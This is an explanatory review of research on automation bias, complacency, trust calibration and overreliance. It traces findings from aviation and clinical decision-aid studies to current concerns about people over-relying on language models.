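# Automation bias, complacency and trust calibration as antecedents of overreliance on language models

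## What do automation bias, complacency, calibrated trust and overreliance mean?

People sometimes accept wrong advice from computers, which researchers call overreliance. In a 2023 court case, lawyers filed a brief that cited six earlier cases that did not exist. A large language model, a program that produces text in answer to a request, had made up the citations, and the lawyers did not know it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the case to argue that even skilled professionals accept wrong output when it sounds plausible, especially when they lack the time to examine it. The lawyers could have searched for each citation in a legal database. The time and effort that such a check takes is called its verification cost, and here it was small compared with the loss.

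Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, had examined overreliance on automation among pilots and clinicians for decades before language models existed. They focused on decision aids, which are automated systems that monitor, alert or advise while a person makes the final decision. Most of the vocabulary in current warnings about AI comes from that work, though some terms have changed meaning.

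### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed studies of how people work with automation and grouped the findings under four terms. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead the operator to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

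False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can outnumber true ones when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The operator then hears about ten false alarms for every true one and learns to ignore the sound. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

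An accident on the Washington subway fits the description of abuse. On 6 January 1996 a Metrorail train under automatic control failed to stop at its last station, ran into the yard beyond and struck a parked train, killing the operator. Tests afterwards found no defect in the brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, put much of the blame on management. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), the transit authority had made automatic operation the standard mode at all times and in all weather before it understood the limits of the control system. Two months before the crash it had ended routine manual driving, so operators had no chance to keep up the skill. Because management had taken away the choice to drive manually, it would be wrong to blame the accident on the operator's overreliance.

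In Parasuraman and Riley's account, abuse can also promote misuse and disuse, so one person's overreliance may begin with another person's decision. This part of their scheme is more easily lost than the rest when others summarise it. Ibrahim and colleagues' summary for AI readers describes only two opposite failures, misuse and disuse, both committed by the user.

### Omission, commission, complacency and bias

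People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an aid didn't flag it, and a commission error when they act on an aid's wrong advice. The lawyers' brief was a commission error. They would have made an omission error if they had asked a model to list the risky clauses in a contract, then signed it without noticing a risky clause missing from the list.

Complacency and automation bias are two explanations for such errors. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias means using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Unlike a complacent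 person, someone with automation bias may be looking directly at the output, but treats it as conclusive.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors after wrong advice to automation bias and errors after missing advice to complacency. This division is convenient for designing experiments, but it is not exact. Someone who makes an omission error because they took an aid's silence as proof that all is well has also shown automation bias, since they relied on the aid's output instead of searching.

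It is rarely clear from an accident which explanation applies. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The grounding alone is not enough to tell whether the officers had stopped checking their position or had checked it and believed the display over other evidence. The remedies would differ, because a lighter workload might help an officer who has no time to check but would do little for one who checks and still believes the display.

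### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trusting an automated aid from relying on it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the aid's output. They connect the two through a sequence taken from social psychology: beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

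Circumstances often prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who works with COMPAS, a program that classifies how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge may distrust the program after a bad experience but still base a sentence on it, for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

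Researchers therefore cannot measure reliance with a questionnaire about trust, or trust by counting accepted answers. Earlier research did not always separate the two. For example, a 1995 definition of pilots' trust, quoted by Eckhardt and colleagues, covers both what the pilot believes about the automation and how the pilot behaves towards it.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the aid can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of the aid's capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a mediocre aid almost as much as an excellent one. Machine-learning researchers also apply "calibration" to the model itself, which is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Users may still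 trust a well-calibrated model far too much, for instance because they never see the confidence figures.

### The four outcomes of advice

When researchers treat reliance as a behaviour, they can count how often people accept or reject right and wrong advice. Eckhardt and colleagues define overreliance as accepting wrong advice, underreliance as rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance as accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. For example, if a language model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, accepting any of the 20 wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting any of the 80 right answers is underreliance.

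| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right (80)** | 78: appropriate reliance | 2: underreliance |
| **Model is wrong (20)** | 15: overreliance | 5: appropriate reliance; the user finds the correct answer to 3 |

The overreliance rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the underreliance rate is 2/80, or 2.5%. If the user replaces the two rejected right answers with wrong ones, the final score is 78 + 3 = 81 out of 100, one point higher than the model would have scored alone.

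In general, let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *u* the underreliance rate, *o* the overreliance rate and *c* the share of rejected wrong answers that the user then corrects. Final accuracy is

*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c* = 0.80 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.81.

The formula shows that spotting an error and correcting it are separate abilities. If this user rejected all 20 wrong answers but corrected only three in five, accuracy would rise to 90%, and the other ten questions would end in a wrong answer or none. The 15 wrong answers the user actually accepted are 75% of the model's wrong answers, 16% of the answers the user accepted and 15% of all answers, so a reported "rate of overreliance" means little without its denominator.

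Some researchers report only how often people agree with the aid, which Eckhardt and colleagues call the agreement fraction. Here it is 93%. A user who accepted all 80 right answers and 13 wrong ones would also agree 93% of the time, but would make fewer errors of both kinds.

A stricter method asks people for their own answer before they see the advice. If somebody had already reached the same wrong answer alone, agreement with the aid may be coincidence. On this method overreliance means changing from a correct answer to an incorrect one after incorrect advice. If the user in the example had started with the correct answer in six of the 15 cases, the count of overreliance would fall from 15 to six. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

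(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

A person who first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75. But asking for a first guess is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept an aid's answer, so this method may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Language models are hard to fit into the table for two reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Researchers must therefore decide what counts as a wrong answer before they start counting. Omission errors are also hard to classify, because the user received no warning to accept or reject. Researchers can treat the model's silence as advice that nothing is wrong, but only in tasks where every problem is known.

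### Two senses of overreliance, and a third use of the word

*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review for Microsoft of about 60 papers, defines overreliance as users starting to accept incorrect outputs. Ibrahim and colleagues define it more broadly as reliance on a model beyond its capabilities, which also includes handing over decisions that a person should have kept.

The two definitions can classify the same case differently when luck affects the outcome. A doctor who copies a model's dosage without checking it, and happens to receive the right one, has not overrelied in the narrow sense. She may have in the broad sense, since the model might not merit that much confidence. A doctor who checks carefully and still accepts a wrong output has overrelied in the narrow sense, although it is hard to say that she behaved badly. The narrow sense is easier to measure, and most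 experiments use it, but the broad sense is closer to what a hospital would want to prevent. *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) treats overreliance and underreliance as two forms of inappropriate reliance. A user who ignores the model avoids all its wrong answers but also loses all its right ones.

More recently, the term "overreliance" has also been applied to emotional life. Ibrahim and colleagues write that users may "overrely" on language models for emotional support or companionship, but they distinguish this emotional overdependence, an inappropriate attachment that may displace human relationships, from overreliance on models for tasks. The distinction is sound, because a person can become dependent on a chatbot that never makes a factual mistake. The four outcomes in the table don't cover that kind of dependence, and better error-checking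 would not help the person.

### System cards, and the order of events

Warnings about overreliance now reach the public largely through system cards, documents in which developers describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. The developer writes the card, sometimes with results from outside testers, and chooses what to include and which earlier research to cite. A card is therefore better evidence of what the developer says about a risk than of how large the risk is.

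The main steps from the cockpit to the system card were these:

- **1990s:** Researchers in aviation run experiments on how pilots and other volunteers monitor automation and respond to its errors. Parasuraman and Riley publish their four-part division in 1997.
- **2000s:** Studies of computer aids in clinics ask whether wrong or missing prompts lead clinicians into error.
- **2004:** Lee and See set out their theory of appropriate trust in automation.
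- **2022:** Passi and Vorvoreanu's review for Microsoft gathers research on overreliance for people who build AI products.
- **2023:** OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a system card for its model GPT-4 that names overreliance as a risk.

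## What did the aviation studies find?

On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on. While they worked on it, the autopilot stopped holding altitude, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades. The altimeters showed the descent, and the NTSB blamed the crew for failing to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes.

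By the 1980s airlines were buying aircraft in which computers did far more of the work. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) described the pilot of such an aircraft as a manager whose main task was to watch the displays for deviations, which were rare because the computers were so reliable. Psychologists call this a vigilance task. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth tested how long people could watch for rare signals like those radar operators look for, and found that people detected fewer of them within about half an hour.

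Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why more reliable automation could leave operators less ready for its failure. She was writing about industrial plants, but her argument applies equally to cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can, because they expect machines to do it better than people, and leave the rest to the operator. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes what is left as an arbitrary collection of tasks that may not make up a satisfying job. The operator still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, but people are bad at watching for rare events. By the time they have to take over, they are also out of practice, and the situations that defeat the automation tend to be the hard ones.

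Bainbridge gave reasons to expect poor monitoring but ran no experiment, so other researchers had to find out how poor it was and under what conditions.

### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a PC flight simulation. In the main experiment, each person kept a target centred by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The person was supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine's reliability was constant, either high (about 88% of malfunctions detected) or low (about 56%). For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions.

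After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching what it missed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives detection rates of 33% with constant reliability and 82% with variable reliability. The researchers then repeated the test without the joystick and fuel tasks, so that people only had to monitor. Detection was very good and did not depend on whether the routine's reliability varied.

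The second result suggests that people missed malfunctions because they had to share their attention between the automated task and the manual ones. If the cause were boredom from watching, those who only watched should have missed the most, but they missed few. Neither Mackworth's finding about vigilance nor the part of Bainbridge's argument that relies on that finding explains this result.

The experiment is a limited guide to real cockpits. Even the better routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so participants met failures every few minutes, while an airline pilot may go years without meeting a serious one.

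### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

An early study by Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave reason to doubt that professionals are more careful than the participants in these laboratory tests, who had little at stake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that during a simulated engine fire in the study, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not burning when an automated checklist wrongly advised them to. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

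In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to do or report something, giving the pilots a chance to make an omission error. The display also falsely reported an engine fire, which gave them a chance to make a commission error.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. The pilots could therefore have recognised the message as false, but they shut down the engine anyway.

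When pilots later described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared. This makes it hard to identify their original mistake. A pilot may have glanced at the other indicators and seen what the message had led him to expect, or he may have looked at nothing else and filled in the missing cues later because they normally accompany a fire warning. In either case, a crew member's sincere statement that he checked is weak evidence that he did, which is a problem for accident investigators as well as experimenters.

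Mosier and colleagues could not say how many of the missed events pilots would have caught without automation, because every pilot had it. People also miss events when they use manual equipment, so measuring the aid's effect required a comparison group that faced the same events without it.

### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published that experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it most fully. Eighty students, tested one at a time, used a simplified flight display. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Across eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required their attention.

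All the students had the gauges and the map, and half also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave directives that contradicted the gauges or map.

Of the six events that the aid did not announce, aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) and unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.) Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

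Even so, the aided group did better overall. The averages below follow from the figures in Skitka's report.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. Aviation Today said the disparity on the aid's failures should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Whether that alarm is justified depends on how often the aid fails and how much harm each failure does. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it got right and lowered accuracy by about 52 points on events it got wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, the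 aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. The threshold would be far lower if a failure did more harm than an ordinary miss, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine.

Aided and unaided students did not differ significantly in how well they tracked the target with the joystick, and they reported equal difficulty and effort. If the aid had freed attention for flying, the aided students should have tracked the target better. They missed more of the unannounced events without any measurable gain on tracking, the task that needed most of their attention.

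### Accountability, second crew members and training

The obvious remedies were to hold people responsible for mistakes, to give them a colleague and to warn them. Researchers tried all three.

In the 1998 study, the experimenters made some of the pilots formally accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison was post hoc, so it cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors than other students. A plausible reason for the difference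 is that professional pilots already expect to answer for what they do, so an experimenter can add little.

To test crews, Skitka and her colleagues recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while both watched for events, and the co-pilot was also given multiplication problems to simulate a real co-pilot's other work. Having a second person made no detectable difference to errors of either kind. A parallel study of professional crews at NASA also found that automation bias persisted with two people, although it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

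The same experiment varied what students learned beforehand. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and another was told that they must. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

The prompt had no effect, and the order to check did not reliably reduce errors. Students who were taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 in the group told that they could check and 3.31 in the group told that they must. But the lesson did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong directive gives people an occasion to remember the warning, and they have no such reminder when the aid gives no alert.

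### Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation by attention

Parasuraman and Manzey's review combined complacency and automation bias in one model. The model begins with complacency potential, which is a tendency to watch a particular system less closely. This tendency depends partly on the person, including their experience and attitude to technology, and partly on the system. It is stronger when the system is reliable, behaves consistently and makes more of the decision for the person.

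This tendency affects behaviour when something else needs attention. A pilot who has to hold a joystick and answer radio calls cannot watch everything, so he gives less attention to the task the automation is handling, where it seems least needed. If he had nothing else to do, he might be just as inclined to trust the automation but still watch it well, as people did in the 1993 experiment where monitoring was their only task.

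The pilot may not look at the gauge, or may look at it without taking in what it shows because he is thinking about something else or already believes the aid. Either lapse of attention is harmless as long as the aid is right, but leads to an omission or commission error when it is wrong.

Every uneventful flight seems to confirm that he did not need to check, so his complacency potential rises for the next one. If he notices a failure, it falls again. The 1993 results fit this pattern. People whose automated routine kept returning to low reliability met a new run of failures every 20 minutes, which may have kept them from neglecting their checks.

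The feedback also helps to explain why experts are affected too, since they have usually had more uneventful hours than anyone else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports both complacency and automation bias in experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors. The model would predict this, but experience cannot be randomly assigned, and the more experienced pilots may have differed in other ways.

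In Skitka's study, teaching students about the errors reduced automation bias but did not prevent it. Those students still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives, about a third fewer than students given the ordinary instructions. An airline would consider that reduction worth having, so the review is more pessimistic than the evidence requires when it states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

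Seeing an aid fail may also lead people to check it more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later checked more of the information needed to confirm a diagnosis, though still not all of it.

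A weakness of the attention model is that it can explain almost any error. An error counts as a failure of attention whether the person never looked at the gauge or looked at it and still followed the aid. Researchers can check whether people looked by recording their gaze, but it is much harder to tell whether someone who looked failed to take in the reading or understood it and decided to believe the aid.

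### Mental shortcuts or excess trust

Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations of automation bias in the research. Mosier and Skitka treated it as a mental shortcut, in which people follow the aid to save effort because its output is usually right. The other explanation, which Jovchevski and colleagues draw from Parasuraman and Manzey among others, is that people follow a wrong output because they trust the aid more than it deserves.

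The explanations differ over whether the person looks at the contrary evidence. A person who takes a shortcut never reads the gauge, while a person who trusts the aid too much may read it, see that it contradicts the aid and follow the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They consider the weak form a kind of negligence. They think the strong form compromises the person's agency and the duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high, because the person has checked the evidence and still deferred to the machine.

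Both forms require that the contrary evidence was accessible, which for Jovchevski and colleagues means that somebody with the right expertise, making a proper effort, could have recognised it as contradicting the aid. They do not count errors by people whose workload made checking unreasonable. This exclusion is sensible for assigning blame, but it fits poorly with Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which competing work is the main condition for complacency. A pilot too busy to check is a central case in that model but may not count under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition.

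The student experiments offer some support for each explanation. Skitka asked the aided students how often they thought the aid had failed. On average, they put its reliability at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving correct directives, when the true figure was 94% for both. Simple excess trust cannot explain why students who underestimated the aid's reliability on average still followed almost two thirds of its wrong directives.

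Differences between the students give more support to trust as an explanation. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. Commission errors had a correlation of 0.59 with this belief, and of 0.66 with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Students who thought that the aid often gave wrong directives followed fewer of them. The report's summary states the opposite of this last result, but its table, as labelled, has the expected sign. The students answered these questions after the flights, so their behaviour may have shaped their beliefs as much as their beliefs shaped their behaviour.

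Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pattern in Skitka's work that may reconcile the two explanations. When she showed people all the relevant information, how strongly they believed the computer was superior strongly predicted whether they obeyed it. When finding the information took effort, that belief mattered less and vigilance mattered more. The effort of checking may therefore determine whether people see the evidence, and trust may affect what they do after seeing it.

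None of the aviation experiments above establishes how common strong automation bias is. Skitka recorded button presses, and a student who ignored a gauge pressed the same button as one who read it and overruled it. The false fire warning experiment leaves the same doubt, and the pilots' unreliable memories add to it. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors neglect contrary information or give it too little weight.

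The strong form of automation bias also faces a philosophical objection. A person may have little confidence in her own judgement and have found the aid reliable in the past. If she follows the aid when its answer differs from hers, her choice seems sensible, and it is not a bias just because the aid was wrong on this occasion. If we exclude such cases, strong automation bias would apply only to people who follow the aid despite being confident that it is wrong, and there may be few of them.

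Jovchevski and colleagues argue that overtrust depends on what the aid can do, not on the user's self-confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is unsure. He knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but he accepts its high-risk label because the system has generally worked well for him. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

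The loan officer example is convincing but too narrow. He is biased because he defers even though he can tell that the aid is wrong. If a person is right 80% of the time and an aid 94% of the time, and she can't tell which cases the aid gets wrong, she will do best to defer whenever they disagree. She will sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one, and an experimenter who counts those cases as bias will be mislabeling the best available policy. To show strong automation bias, an experimenter has to show that people defer even when the evidence in front of them ought to outweigh the aid's record.

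The best evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues offer comes from a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Each player studied a partner's past choices, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as a human expert's had no significant effect. These players had already seen the evidence against cooperating. The difference between the labels also suggests that they were responding to the idea of an AI, since they had no record of its performance.

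### Is complacency more than a label?

Some researchers objected to the whole line of work on complacency. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should check. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention between them and will miss some faults even when dividing it perfectly, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

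Suppose that looking at a gauge takes enough attention from the flying task to lower an operator's score by one point, and that missing a fault lowers it by 100. If a look has a one in 500 chance of finding a fault, it prevents an average loss of only 0.2 points, so a sensible operator would leave the gauge alone and miss the fault when it came. If the chance is one in 20, a look prevents an average loss of five points, and an operator who doesn't look is checking too little. An experimenter who records only missed faults cannot tell which of these operators is checking too little.

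This is a serious criticism of the 1993 experiment, which compared groups without working out an ideal rate of checking. The variable group's results showed that people could catch more malfunctions, but not that the constant group should have. Two findings partly answer the criticism. Some people in the constant group had an automated routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so frequent checking was likely to be worthwhile for them. And if the aided group in the student experiment had been dividing attention wisely, one would expect better tracking in return for the events they missed, but their tracking did not improve.

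Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that complacency is one of several popular ideas in human factors that only appear to explain what happened. If an investigator's only evidence that a crew was complacent is that they failed to notice a fault, calling them complacent renames the failure without explaining it. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that definitions of complacency replace it with other broad terms, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking it down into something measurable. No observation could disprove a claim that a crew was complacent, and people can make that claim about almost any accident.

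Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They cited a large body of experiments and said that researchers can measure the disputed states through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own reports, and can model them mathematically. They also insisted that the states are distinct from performance. For instance, two pilots may fly equally well while one is close to his limit and the other has attention to spare. That difference will matter as soon as something goes wrong. Researchers can measure it beforehand and use it to predict errors, so the concept is more than a new name for them.

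The paper answers Dekker and Hollnagel's general charge well. It is less complete on complacency, since its title names situation awareness, workload and trust, and it treats complacency mainly as a consequence of trust. It also doesn't supply the standard of checking that Moray and Inagaki had asked for, a requirement that Parasuraman and Manzey accepted two years later. Under their definition, operators are complacent only if they check less often than some standard or optimal rate and this affects the system's performance, usually through a missed malfunction.

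Researchers have met that definition in some tasks. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey knew which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count how many the person opened. People opened too few, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be among those who had checked least. Where no one can list the necessary readings, eye tracking gives a rougher measure. In a study by Metzger and Parasuraman, described in the 2010 review, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar display less often with an aid than without one. Both studies measured checking separately from the error, so the charge of circularity does not apply to them.

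Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) continue the criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They apply Bainbridge's idea to the field itself, arguing that its usual remedies, including training, procedures and more automation, can add to the problems they are meant to solve. The null results for a second crew member and for the word "Verify" partly support this argument, although the lesson about errors did help.

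Their objection still applies to how people use the word "complacency" after an accident. Nobody recorded where the crew of Flight 401 were looking or worked out how often they should have looked at the altimeter. Calling them complacent adds nothing to the fact that they were not watching it, and it draws attention away from the better explanation, which is that the landing-gear light distracted them.

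## What did the clinical studies find?

Unlike an autopilot, which flies the aircraft while the crew watch it, most clinical aids only advise. They might mark a patient's X-ray or warn about a prescription, one patient at a time, and the clinician decides what to do. She can often check the evidence herself, for example by looking at the X-ray, and one might expect this to protect her from the aid's mistakes.

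Most of the aids in these studies also differ from language models in that they give a fixed kind of output, such as a mark, a category or a one-line reading, and clinicians cannot ask them follow-up questions.

### Cancers that the computer missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied a program that marks possible signs of cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays). A reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers had judged 180 cases with and without the program's prompts, and on average the prompts made no significant difference. But the program had missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails.

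The researchers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and did not tell readers that the program performed unusually badly on it. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the prompts. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers could not tell whether the prompts had misled them or the cases were hard. To find out, the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without prompts.

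| Cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 30 normal cases | 90% | 86% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible. Six senior readers looked at the films again, this time knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded that nobody could have detected six of them. Without those six, only five unmarked cancers remained. Readers with prompts made the correct decision on them 33% of the time, compared with 54% for readers without prompts.

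The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without, so weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain the result. However, the readers with prompts also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer of the normal cases. Neither difference was significant, but together they suggest that this group was more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance could explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, because the gap on correctly marked cancers was only nine points.

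Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2022) describe this experiment inaccurately in *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias*, writing that oncologists accepted incorrect advice in 33% to 40% of cases. The readers were radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians, and the 2004 paper gives no such rate. A simple acceptance rate would also be misleading, because readers failed to recall unmarked cancers 54% of the time even without prompts, compared with 79% with them.

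Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for these omission errors. Readers may have stopped searching a film early because it had no marks, or they may have found something ambiguous and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. In the second case, they would have been using the program to help with diagnosis, although its makers designed it only to draw attention to suspicious areas.

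In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme judge 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they fixated slightly less often on these cases when using the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This small drop gives little sign that readers had stopped searching, so some of them may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

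Among women with a healthy breast that the AI wrongly marked, the share whom readers correctly decided not to recall rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. This is the opposite of a commission error, and it fits the report in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Because everyone read without the AI first, a simpler explanation is also possible. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and recall fewer healthy women.

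PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a drug error in which it is clearer that the person had looked. A nurse noticed that a dispensing cabinet's screen disagreed with the patient's medication record, and she believed the screen. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of Dilantin, which prevents seizures, and by the next morning had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this strong automation bias.

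### Advice that spoils right answers

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) searched several fields of research to estimate how often clinicians make errors because of automation bias. Their review, *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, included 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), gives more detail. She considers the clearest measure to be the negative consultation, in which a clinician who has the right answer consults the aid and changes to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in the four studies that reported it.

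The same aids corrected many answers. In a 1999 study by Friedman, clinicians gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost one in 6%. In a 2005 study by Westbrook, they were right 29% of the time before using an information system and 50% of the time afterwards, although in 7% of cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The other figures for Westbrook's study follow by subtraction. For every 100 cases:

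| | Right after using the system | Wrong after using the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| **Wrong before** | 28 | 43 | 71 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Clinicians using the system corrected four wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one, so the system was clearly useful. But they also changed almost a quarter of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. The benefit would disappear if each new error did four times as much harm as each correction did good.

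Automation bias can occur even when a tool improves results overall, as in Skitka's student experiment, or makes no overall difference. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis of the British mammogram trial found that the prompts helped in some cases and harmed in others, depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case. Newer systems can improve results overall. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support.

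Some negative consultations may have other causes. In McKibbon's 2006 study, one of the four, doctors chose which electronic sources to consult, so a doctor could have misread a correct article.

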